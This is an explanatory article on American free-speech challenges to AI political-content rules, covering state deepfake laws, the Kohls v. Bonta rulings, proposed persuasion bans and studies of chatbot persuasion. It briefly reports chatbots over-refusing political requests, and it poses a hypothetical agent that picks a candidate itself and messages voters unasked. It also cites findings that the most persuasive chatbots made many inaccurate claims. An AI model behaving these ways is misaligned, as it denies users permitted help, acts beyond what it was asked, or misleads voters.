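# Free-speech objections to restricting AI political content

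## What is being restricted, who objects, and the free-speech rules they rely on

Free-speech objections to restricting AI political content are arguments, most of them American, against rules that stop people from using artificial intelligence to make or spread political messages. Civil-liberties groups, satirists, technology companies and some legal scholars have raised them in court and before legislatures. Objectors can accept that AI can produce a convincing lie about a candidate and still oppose letting officials or a software company decide which political speech is true. They also object that honest speech gets restricted in the process.

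"Restriction" here covers state laws that regulate election deepfakes, proposals to ban AI-written political persuasion, whether true or false, and AI companies' own rules, under which a chatbot may decline to write political material at all.

### Deepfake laws, persuasion bans and company rules

An election deepfake is digitally made or altered audio, image or video that shows a candidate or official saying or doing something they did not. California and Texas passed the first laws against them in 2019. An anonymous video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, look drunk prompted the laws, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*. The video was hardly a deepfake, and some observers called it a "cheapfake", a clip altered with basic editing techniques, as Stewart and Littau note in *The Right to Lie with AI?* Legislators have had trouble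 defining the technology ever since, which is the main practical complaint in Powers Gardner and Cleland's *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (2026). If a statute defines AI narrowly, a liar can switch tools, but a broad definition covers ordinary photo editing.

Thirty-one states have laws on political deepfakes, according to a June 2026 report by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Of these, 28 require a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even when they are labeled, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states with bans. Many of the laws apply only near an election, most often in the 90 days before it. Congress has passed no law on deepfake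 political ads.

The terms "ban" and "label rule" don't fully describe how these laws work. Louisiana's label rule allows an ad to show a state or local candidate in a scene that never happened if it carries a clear warning. Leaving the warning off can bring up to two years in prison if the ad damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters. Maryland's ban carries a maximum of five years, and a label does not make a prohibited fake lawful. But prosecutors there must show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing a vote, and that a voter or petition suffered harm or the person intended such harm, which the statute does not define. An unlabelled fake that misleads voters about a candidate can therefore be a crime in Louisiana without automatically being one in Maryland.

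A ban on AI persuasion would go further than either, because it would cover true messages. The usual target is political messages written to persuade a particular person or demographic group to support a candidate or position. Campaigns already use chatbots for this. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign would not endorse. Existing statutes mostly do not restrict such conversations. Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide, sorts state laws into label rules, bans on deceptive impersonation, and rights over one's own likeness and voice. A chatbot that argued honestly for a candidate and imitated nobody would fit none of those categories, so banning it would require a new kind of law.

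Under company rules, a chatbot can refuse a request without any statute requiring it, and the user cannot appeal to a judge. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, wants stronger safeguards after tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found the existing ones inadequate. Free-speech groups, by contrast, complain that chatbots refuse too much.

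The First Amendment binds governments, not private companies, so a user whom a chatbot refuses to help has lost no constitutional right. The objection to refusals is ethical and political, and concerns what a company with great influence over public debate ought to do. Stewart and Littau recount that courts have already dismissed similar claims against YouTube and Facebook because those companies are not arms of the state. Judges have also held that social media companies have their own First Amendment right to decide what they publish. A law that forced a chatbot to write campaign material might conflict with the same right.

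Removing content becomes government action when a statute requires it, even if a private company carries it out. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to take down certain deceptive election content. In the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF to California* (2026), the group's lawyer Zac Morgan accused the state of wanting to "use social media platforms to do the dirty work".

### Who objects and who defends

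The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is a nonpartisan nonprofit that has litigated for free speech since 1999. TechFreedom is a Washington think tank that favours technological progress and opposes government control of online speech. Both describe their interests in a joint court filing that supports the challengers of AB 2655, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026), TechFreedom's internet policy counsel, argues that most current proposals to control what AI may say would fail in court, and that states have little room to act.

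Other objectors represent clients or members affected by the laws. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a small nonprofit law firm, represents Christopher Kohls, whose parody video of Kamala Harris led to the case *Kohls v. Bonta*. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organisation, represents the satirical site The Babylon Bee. NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies. Some of these laws would require those companies to remove and label content, so NetChoice's free-speech argument also serves their commercial interests. FIRE's lawyers have represented NetChoice in a separate California case. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, is relevant here mostly for its work on what chatbots decline to say.

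The coalition leans libertarian and conservative. The Cato Institute filed its own brief against AB 2655, and the Manhattan Institute and Americans for Prosperity Foundation joined the Washington Legal Foundation's brief. State legislatures show the same lean, but more weakly. In the five states where bills had advanced furthest by early 2025, 83 per cent of votes cast were in favour, and all but one of the votes against came from Republicans, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025).

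The two best-known civil-liberties groups on the other side of American politics have both objected, but the record is thin. In January 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union's Georgia affiliate opposed a bill to criminalise deepfakes of candidates, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote in 2018 that existing law already covered faked videos. The first statement concerns a single state's bill and the second predates every law in the count, so neither is good evidence of where the national organisations stand on the current laws.

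State attorneys general lead the defence, partly because defending statutes is their job. Keith Ellison has done so in Minnesota and Rob Bonta in California. In January 2026, Bonta asked a federal appeals court to revive AB 2655, as MediaPost reported in *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Two nonprofits filed briefs supporting California in the trial court: the Electronic Privacy Information Center (*Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2025) and the Campaign Legal Center (2025), which works on election law.

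Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, campaigns for these laws state by state and makes the simplest case for them. In its *Tracker* of state bills, the group argues that a fake could appear days or hours before the vote, leaving no time to debunk it. That argument challenges a premise the free-speech side relies on, that true speech can catch up with false speech.

### Why the Constitution protects most lies

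Suppose that two days before a town election, a resident named Hale delivers a leaflet to every home claiming that Councillor Ortiz voted to close the public swimming pool. Hale knows the claim is false. Suppose also that state law makes it a crime, within 90 days of an election, to distribute a false statement likely to harm a candidate's chances. Can the state punish Hale?

A court would first ask what the law targets. A rule against leaving any paper on a doorstep applies regardless of what is printed on it. The law against Hale applies to speech because of its subject and message, which makes it a content-based law, and courts presume such laws unconstitutional. It also punishes false claims that hurt a candidate but not those that flatter one, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination and which makes the law even harder for the state to defend.

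The state's natural reply is that a deliberate lie deserves no protection. The leading decision on this argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, newly elected to a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made that claim a federal crime, but six of the nine justices held that the Act violated the First Amendment.

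Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, began with the few categories in which government may punish speech for its content, including incitement, defamation, fraud, true threats and speech integral to a crime. Falsehood alone is not one of these categories. If it were, he reasoned, the government could list subjects on which it would punish false statements, and no principle would limit that list.

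Some lies are punishable, though, and small changes to Hale's leaflet show why. If it accuses Ortiz of taking a bribe, it may be defamation, because it injures a particular person's reputation. Even then, a public official has to show that Hale knew the charge was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If the leaflet collects money for a save-the-pool fund that does not exist, it is fraud. If Hale signs it as an election officer, laws against impersonating officials apply, and these protect the workings of government. In each case the law punishes the lie for the harm it does. The Stolen Valor Act instead targeted what Kennedy called "falsity and nothing more", and the law against Hale does the same, or very nearly.

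FIRE bases its policy position on this distinction. Its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that fraud and defamation law apply to AI content as they do to any other content, and that legislators should enforce those laws before writing new ones.

*Alvarez* is a weaker precedent than its frequent citation suggests, because no five justices agreed on the test. Justice Kennedy and three others applied the most demanding one. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny, which weighs a law's harm to speech against its benefits and asks whether a narrower law would achieve them. Three dissenters would have upheld the Act. This split leaves defenders of deepfake laws some room to argue for Breyer's lighter test, which he thought suitable for false statements about easily verifiable facts. Whether a candidate ever spoke the words in a video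 looks like such a fact.

But Breyer, whom both sides quote fairly, also discussed political lies specifically in the full opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. He observed that political lies are more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting them is also more dangerous, because a prosecution could itself swing the election or selectively target speakers the government dislikes. He concluded that a law on political lies might have to be much narrower, and he left open whether even a narrow law would be valid.

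### Strict scrutiny, overbreadth, vagueness and compelled speech

If Hale's lie is protected speech, the law must pass strict scrutiny. The state has to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest, is actually necessary to serve it, and limits speech as little as possible. Fair elections are a compelling interest, so the dispute is over the other two requirements. The government lost on those in *Alvarez* because it had no evidence that false claims lowered the public's regard for real medals, and because an online list of recipients would have exposed impostors without prosecuting anyone. Ortiz can likewise publish the council's minutes, which would be counterspeech, or answering false speech with more speech.

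But Ortiz has only two days, and the doctrine depends on having enough time to reply, a condition its supporters tend to overlook. Kennedy quoted Justice Brandeis's line from 1927 that the remedy is more speech "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. With Public Citizen's last-minute fake, there may not be. This concern about time supports a law about the final days of a campaign much better than one that runs for 90 days, or for the 120 that California chose. Laws can also survive strict scrutiny, as limits on campaigning close to polling places did at the Supreme Court.

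A law can also fail because of its effect on people other than Hale. It is overbroad if it reaches a substantial amount of protected speech along with the speech it may lawfully punish. For example, Hale's neighbour might print a spoof in which Ortiz promises to fill the pool with custard, and a prosecutor could call that a false statement likely to harm a candidate. Most deepfake statutes try to avoid this problem by exempting satire or by covering only fakes that would convince a reasonable person. FIRE still saw this risk in a Vermont bill that, as FIRE read it, would have let a candidate sue someone just for reposting a viral AI meme.

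A law is vague when people cannot tell what it forbids. To apply the phrase "likely to harm a candidate's chances," a leaflet-writer would have to predict how voters will react. Critics can make the same complaint about Maryland's undefined "harm." Vague and overbroad laws both produce what lawyers call a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech for fear of a penalty or a lawsuit.

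If the state instead drops the ban and requires Hale to print a warning on the leaflet, it is compelling speech, which means forcing a speaker to add words. The First Amendment restricts this too. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, which had in effect forced authors to name themselves. The government has more latitude with commercial advertising, where it can require plain facts such as a cut of meat's country of origin. FIRE argues that no such exception covers a blanket duty to disclose the use of AI.

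A narrow label rule has better prospects than a ban, as R Street concedes, though it opposes both. It objects to labels mainly on practical grounds. Once voters expect a warning on every fake, they may assume that anything without one is real, and most political falsehoods, whether or not they involve AI, will never carry a warning.

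## How courts have ruled on election-deepfake laws

By September 2026, federal judges had ruled against deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, while a judge in Minnesota had refused to block that state's law. These are trial-court decisions, so none binds a judge in another case. The California litigation, *Kohls v. Bonta*, deserves the closest reading because Judge John Mendez ruled on the same law twice, the second time after the state and outside groups had defended it in full.

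On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who calls himself Mr Reagan online, posted a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" to X and YouTube. The video mixes real clips of Harris's speeches with an AI imitation of her voice that calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day in a post that drew over 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. Judge Mendez recounts most of these events in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024).

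Newsom signed two bills on 17 September, and lawyers for the satirist Kohls sued minutes later, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Legislators had been working on at least one of the bills, AB 2655, since February, so the bills were not simply a response to him. AB 2655 imposed duties on online platforms. The free-speech rulings concerned the other bill, AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute deepfakes.

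### AB 2839 and the Harris parody

AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing, "with malice", an election communication with materially deceptive content about a candidate, if the content was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. "Materially deceptive content" meant digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Other clauses covered fakes of elected officials, election officials and voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in an election result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for everything except fakes of candidates, continued for 60 days afterwards.

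Some of these terms plainly fit Kohls's video. Software produced the voice, Harris was a candidate, she never spoke the words, and Kohls posted the video 102 days before the election. The law did not exist yet, so he worried about sharing the video again and making more like it.

The malice requirement would not have helped him, because a parodist who invents a politician's lines knows they are false. The statute used "malice" as defamation law does, to cover knowing or reckless falsehood, so the requirement protects a person who shares a fake by mistake.

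The hardest term to apply is "reasonable person". California argued that parody mostly fell outside the law because nobody takes it for a record of real events. The examples in the Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) included a *Saturday Night Live* sketch and a video of Newsom taking Neil Armstrong's first step on the moon. Kohls's video is a harder case because it copied the look of a real campaign ad, and California had told the court in 2024 that a voter might have thought it was real. Musk's post also left out the word "parody", so many people saw the video without it.

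A satirist unsure about the law could add a label saying that the media was manipulated for satire or parody. The label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in type at least as large as the largest other text, so it would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

If he left it off, he could face a lawsuit from any candidate or committee in the election, any elections official, or any "recipient", meaning anyone who saw or heard the video. They could seek damages, legal fees and an order to take the video down, and they could also sue people who reposted it. They had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, but they did not have to prove that the video had fooled anybody.

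### The injunction of October 2024

Kohls asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can grant when a challenger is likely to win. Judge Mendez granted it on 2 October 2024, two weeks after the request and without a hearing. He found that AB 2839 probably violated the First Amendment on its face, meaning in general and not only as applied to Kohls. He did not decide whether the law was too vague.

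California had compared AB 2839 to defamation law. Judge Mendez replied that defamation requires actual harm, while AB 2839 punished content merely "likely" to cause it, and that harm to "electoral prospects" goes well beyond harm to a reputation. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and thought counterspeech and lawsuits under existing defamation, privacy and copyright law were less restrictive ways to deal with fakes.

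The only provision that survived required audio-only material to include a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between. Neither side had discussed this rule, and Mendez thought it looked reasonable. The order stopped the state's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing the rest of the law against anyone. California did not appeal.

### The judgment of August 2025

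The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who posts about politics, later joined the case. On 29 August 2025, Mendez issued the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a final victory for all three challengers. This time he found the whole law unconstitutional, including the audio rule. That rule appeared in a section about candidates who make fakes of themselves, so it treated some speakers differently from others.

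Judge Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 and urged Democrats not to vote. Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied, so the remaining dispute was over how California had chosen to pursue that interest.

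Mendez's broadest objection was viewpoint discrimination. AB 2839 could prohibit a video of Harris confessing to incompetence but not an equally convincing one of her rescuing a child from a river.

This finding also defeated the defenders' main legal argument. California and EPIC had pointed out that a court should strike down a speech law on its face only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. EPIC complained that the challengers had discussed only parody, and that the court was guessing at the law's effects because nobody had ever enforced it. Some applications looked easy to defend. A fake video of an election official giving the wrong polling date resembles impersonating a government officer, which states may already punish. EPIC also compared fake endorsements to the misuse of a person's name or likeness. Mendez answered that a law that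 discriminates by viewpoint does so every time anyone applies it, so its good applications cannot save it.

Taken alone, that answer would also count against defamation law, which is one-sided in the same way because nobody can sue over false praise. In Judge Mendez's account, defamation differs because it is an old and narrow exception to free speech, with limits that AB 2839 lacked. Most importantly, only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation, while almost anyone could sue under AB 2839. In his view, this invited malicious lawsuits and let any viewer act as a "censorship czar".

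Mendez cited EPIC as conceding that the law "sweeps more broadly" than the older rules, which is slightly unfair to its brief. EPIC said the law was broader "in some ways" than the rule on misuse of a likeness, but argued that the purpose was the same. However, its example of that breadth was the range of people who could sue, which was the feature that troubled Mendez most.

On parody, Mendez found that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". California had a reasonable reply. A joke usually depends on the audience knowing it is a joke, and a label inside the video would have stayed there when Musk shared it. But the state had to defend the label its law required, which was so large that it would have covered the picture in Kohls's video. The state offered to drop the type-size rule and keep the rest. Mendez refused because, with the main ban gone, the state would be requiring labels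 on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive.

Judge Mendez also ruled on vagueness, which the first order had not addressed. Whether a fake helps or harms a candidate depends on who is watching. Mendez gave the example of a fake ad in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and repel other voters. At the hearing on 5 August, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video. Either answer would have weakened the state's case. If the law covered the video, it applied to a work with "parody" in its title, and if it did not, California had to explain why it had earlier said that voters might believe the video. Mendez reasoned that if the state could not classify the video behind the lawsuit, satirists could not be expected to classify their own.

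The weakest part of the judgment is its treatment of counterspeech. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread faster than corrections and are "sticky", meaning they keep influencing people who have learned they are fake. Mendez preferred the challengers' evidence that platforms were already using fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes. But the existence of a tool does not show that it works in the last two days of a campaign. EPIC had made the sharper point that there is no complete list of what a candidate has said and done, as there is of the medal recipients in *Alvarez*. The burden of proof settled the matter, because strict scrutiny required California to show that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it had not seriously explored them.

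Although the judgment is broad, it bars the attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against only the three named challengers. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people outside the case. Mendez did not cite that decision, but the narrower order is consistent with it. Another satirist could therefore cite the ruling as a strong precedent, but the order would not protect them. The order also does not bind the private citizens who can sue under the law.

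California does not appear to have appealed this judgment. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists one appeal, filed on 19 September 2025, and it raises questions only about AB 2655. So no appeals court seems to be reviewing Mendez's reasoning on AB 2839.

### AB 2655 and the platforms

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to let residents report deceptive election content, respond to each report within 36 hours, and, within 72 hours, remove or label any content that qualified. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could sue platforms that failed to comply. Unlike AB 2839, AB 2655 exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, though it did not define either term.

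Judge Mendez ruled against AB 2655 without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 20 August 2025) rests on Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability as publishers of what their users post and, as federal law, overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez reasoned that deciding whether to take down a user's post is what a publisher does, and that adding a label is much like editing.

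The judge also thought compliance would be nearly impossible, because a platform cannot know what every candidate has or has not said. California will have at least 866 candidates in 2026, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026). EPIC used the same lack of a complete record of candidates' words to defend AB 2839. Without such a record, a fake is hard to rebut, and it is also hard for a platform to identify on a deadline.

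The brief quotes a legislative committee that, before the vote, relayed a related warning from industry groups and the American Civil Liberties Union that platforms would remove posts they were unsure about. The law did not penalize platforms for removing too much. Rumble, the video platform that challenged the law alongside X, receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and relies on people watching videos to enforce its rules.

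In its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, California argues that AB 2655 does not punish platforms for acting as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice about the covered content. Alliance Defending Freedom replies that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice, which seems the more natural reading. Even FIRE and TechFreedom (2026), whose main concern is free speech, put Section 230 first in their brief.

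Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the timeline from Kohls's lawyers lists nothing later. The challengers have also asked the court to rule on the First Amendment, but it could uphold the judgment on Section 230 alone. If it throws out the judgment instead, the state's promise not to enforce AB 2655 against online services will end, and the free-speech claims that Mendez set aside will matter again.

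### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

The Babylon Bee won a second case on 30 January 2026, when a federal court in Hawaii ruled against that state's Act 191 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. In the California appeal, its lawyers now cite the Hawaii decision, including where their brief lists less restrictive ways to deal with deepfakes.

In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee that had already been accused of violating SB 25, Montana's deepfake statute, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The case, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, is a useful companion to *Kohls* because it counters the complaint that judges are striking down these laws over hypothetical prosecutions. As in California's final judgment, the relief covers only the plaintiffs.

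The exception is Minnesota, where Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024 over a law that makes some election deepfakes a crime. In January 2025 the federal trial court denied them a preliminary injunction. It held that Kohls lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because the law did not threaten him, since a reasonable viewer would not mistake a video labelled as parody for the real thing. The court found that Franson had waited too long after the law passed to claim an emergency.

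The same satirist, with the same kind of video, won in California and lost in Minnesota. Part of the reason is tactical. California never disputed that Kohls had standing, and it had conceded that the Harris video might fool people. In Minnesota, the argument that the law doesn't cover parody kept him out of court. Minnesota's victory is limited, though, because the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The litigation also continued. The Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* mentions the group's own recent brief in the case, *Kohls v. Ellison*.

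### What legislators can still try

Mendez suggested several narrower laws in the 2025 judgment. These suggestions are not binding, but they show which parts of AB 2839 he objected to.

The legally safest restriction is a ban on lies about when, where and how to vote. Such claims are easy to check, and a false one can keep someone from voting. In a 2018 case that EPIC quotes, the Supreme Court said it had no doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. Such a ban would cover a cloned voice announcing the wrong election day, but not a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.

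For a fake like that, Mendez proposed letting only the candidates it harmed sue, as in defamation. A state could also punish false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. Both ideas require proof of harm rather than a prediction of it, which would remove much of the vagueness. But they give up most of what California wanted, which was to stop a fake before it spread. A candidate smeared two days before the vote might lose the election and not win damages until a year later. As California's attorney general argued, defamation law also does little about a fake that damages trust in the vote count without injuring anyone's reputation.

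The largest open question is whether states can require labels, since most states with deepfake laws rely on them. In 2024 Judge Mendez wrote that a narrow enough label requirement could be constitutional, but in 2025 he applied strict scrutiny to compelled labels. He faulted California's requirement partly for singling out satire and candidates instead of covering deceptive content generally. Requiring a small label on every realistic fake would avoid that fault and leave the picture visible, but it would still force satirists to add words to their work. Protect Democracy (2024), which filed a brief supporting neither side at the first stage of the case, argued that disclosure laws for political deepfakes can be justified and that many such deepfakes are not protected speech.

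States can also respond to deepfakes by paying for fact-checking or public education, which doesn't restrict anyone's speech. But to require platforms to remove or label deepfakes, states will need Congress to change Section 230, unless the Ninth Circuit reads it more narrowly than Mendez did.

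## The case against banning AI political persuasion, and the evidence on harm and chill

No American law appears to ban AI political persuasion outright, including honest arguments. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that, as of October 2026, no federal law dealt specifically with AI in politics. Wiley's guide to state laws lists no ban on AI political persuasion, but such guides mostly cover enacted laws, so they don't rule out a ban that was proposed but not passed.

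The closest existing rule to a ban on AI political persuasion is a federal law that forbids most calls to mobile phones in an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient has agreed. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The rule applies even to truthful political calls, but it limits how a campaign delivers its message, so a campaign can still use AI to write whatever it likes.

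Nobody has enacted a ban on AI persuasion, so the objection is to a hypothetical law. The principles behind the objection appear most fully in the brief that FIRE and TechFreedom filed in March 2026 against AB 2655, California's law on removing deepfakes from platforms. The brief never discusses AI-written persuasion, so applying it to a persuasion ban extends its argument.

### The objectors' argument

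FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) calls AI an "expressive tool", which would make a campaigner who drafts with a chatbot as much a speaker as one who uses a printing press. FIRE and TechFreedom point out that earlier media also met resistance. Rulers suppressed the printing press, critics thought the telegraph "too fast for the truth", and radio and television raised fears of propaganda. The groups quote the Supreme Court's 2011 decision on violent video games, which held that free-speech principles do not change when a new medium arrives. But the history supports their case less than they suggest, because the Court allowed the government to regulate broadcasting more heavily than print.

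Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, urges readers who dislike AI companies to think about their own rights instead of the companies'. In *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a town could not decide for its residents which leafleteers might come to the door. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made people confirm with the post office that they wanted to receive foreign political propaganda. *Lamont* is more useful here because the Court based its decision on the recipient's rights, and if readers have a right to receive a message, it matters less who or what wrote it.

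On this view, persuasion itself cannot be the harm. "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful," Barthold writes. If a chatbot gives a voter accurate reasons to support a school tax and the voter changes sides, the campaign has done what campaigns are meant to do. FIRE and TechFreedom quote a 1998 Washington Supreme Court opinion that called it "patronizing and paternalistic" for a state to shield voters from political falsehoods. Shielding them from true arguments would be even harder to justify.

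Finally, the objectors say the state has less restrictive options. FIRE and TechFreedom argue that a state must prove an existing problem and a direct causal link between the harm and the speech it restricts. They cite *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which a federal appeals court rejected Minnesota's ban on false claims about ballot measures because the state had offered common sense instead of evidence. They say California should rely on counterspeech and, if it wants to do more, pay for civic and digital education. Laws against fraud and defamation would still apply to anything a chatbot wrote.

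No court has ruled on a persuasion ban, but it would probably be harder to defend than a deepfake law. FIRE and TechFreedom argue that AB 2655, a deepfake law, fails simply because it reaches some true messages. Their example is a Senate Republican ad from March 2026, in which a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, spoke words that Talarico himself had written. A persuasion ban would deliberately restrict true speech of this kind, which AB 2655 covered only by accident.

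One legal advantage of such a ban is that it could treat both parties alike and so avoid the viewpoint discrimination for which the court struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Legislators might do better still to limit all automated messaging, because a rule aimed only at political messages would not be neutral as to subject. When political consultants asked the Supreme Court to end the robocall ban in 2020, the Court removed an exception for collectors of government debt and left the ban standing.

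### The case for restrictions

Supporters of restrictions first point to scale. A campaign that relies on volunteers can hold only so many conversations, and it needs volunteers who believe in the candidate enough to turn up. A chatbot removes both limits. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that the campaign with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have stronger cases or better advocates.

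Hidden tailoring is a better argument for restriction because it weakens counterspeech, the remedy objectors prefer. Opponents can't rebut a campaign's claims without knowing what they are, and they won't know if a chatbot tells renters one thing and landlords another in thousands of private conversations. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, recommend telling people when they are talking to an AI and limiting political outreach. Disclosure would restrict less speech than a ban, but by itself it would not show rivals what the chatbot had told voters.

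The most ambitious argument is that AI output is not protected speech, since no human means it. If courts accepted this, a state's restrictions on it would not have to pass strict scrutiny.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue for protecting AI output as speech. They agree that a program has no rights of its own, but base their case on the rights of the company that designed it, users who want to read its answers, and users who speak with its help. They give the users' rights the most weight. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, answers that a developer does not intend to communicate any particular output, because a general-purpose model can produce almost anything, including things its makers tried to prevent. EPIC's Megan Iorio sides with Salib. Barthold replies that companies choose the training data, set the model's goals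 and build its filters, and that the Supreme Court has protected similar control over newspapers, parades and social media feeds.

Salib has the better account of the company's role, because no employee reads a chatbot's reply before it is sent, the way a newspaper editor reads an article before it is published. But the users still have their own rights, which do not depend on what the company intended.

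Courts have said little about whether AI output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold thinks this defies "law and logic". However, the judge left the question open for a later stage and allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties then settled, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

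Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media moderation. She asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI decide which posts are hateful. In *Kohls*, by contrast, the judge readily treated a video with an AI-generated voice as the speech of the man who made it.

### A letter and a bot

Suppose a volunteer for Councillor Ortiz asks a chatbot for a letter to the town's renters, then rewrites the opening, corrects a figure and signs it. The letter is her speech on any of these theories, including Salib's, because she has read the words and chosen to send them as her own. A law against AI-written persuasion would still have to settle whether it covers the letter. If editing exempts the letter, officials would need to know how much she edited, and they could find out only by demanding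 her drafts. If editing does not exempt it, the law would punish her for a signed, accurate letter that she could lawfully have written by hand. Although the letter is tailored to renters, campaigns were writing to renters long before chatbots existed.

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to "improve the town" and leaves it running. The agent decides to support Ortiz and starts messaging residents. No human chose the candidate or read the messages, so the claim that AI is merely a speaker's tool fails. The company's free-speech claim is also weak, since its staff know nothing about Ortiz.

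That leaves only the residents' right to receive the messages, which is a good argument against banning the agent but a poor one against making it identify itself. *Struthers* let each householder decide whom to hear and whom to turn away, and a resident who believes the agent is a neighbour cannot make that decision about it.

Most campaign chatbots fall between these cases. Staff choose which candidate the chatbot supports and write its instructions, but nobody approves each reply. This is close to sending out a canvasser with a script, so the campaign seems to have a strong claim to be the speaker.

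### How persuasive chatbots are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment, with 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes and rated it again. The average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

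Tailoring made the models barely more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's own explanation of their views, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings across studies as conflicting and suggests that researchers have meant different things by personalisation. Still, the biggest dataset offers little support for the fear that a chatbot will find each voter's psychological weak spot. The worry about private, contradictory promises remains, because it does not depend on tailoring being more persuasive.

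Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all the chatbots' claims were rated accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. However, the errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Persuasiveness depended instead on how many claims a chatbot made.

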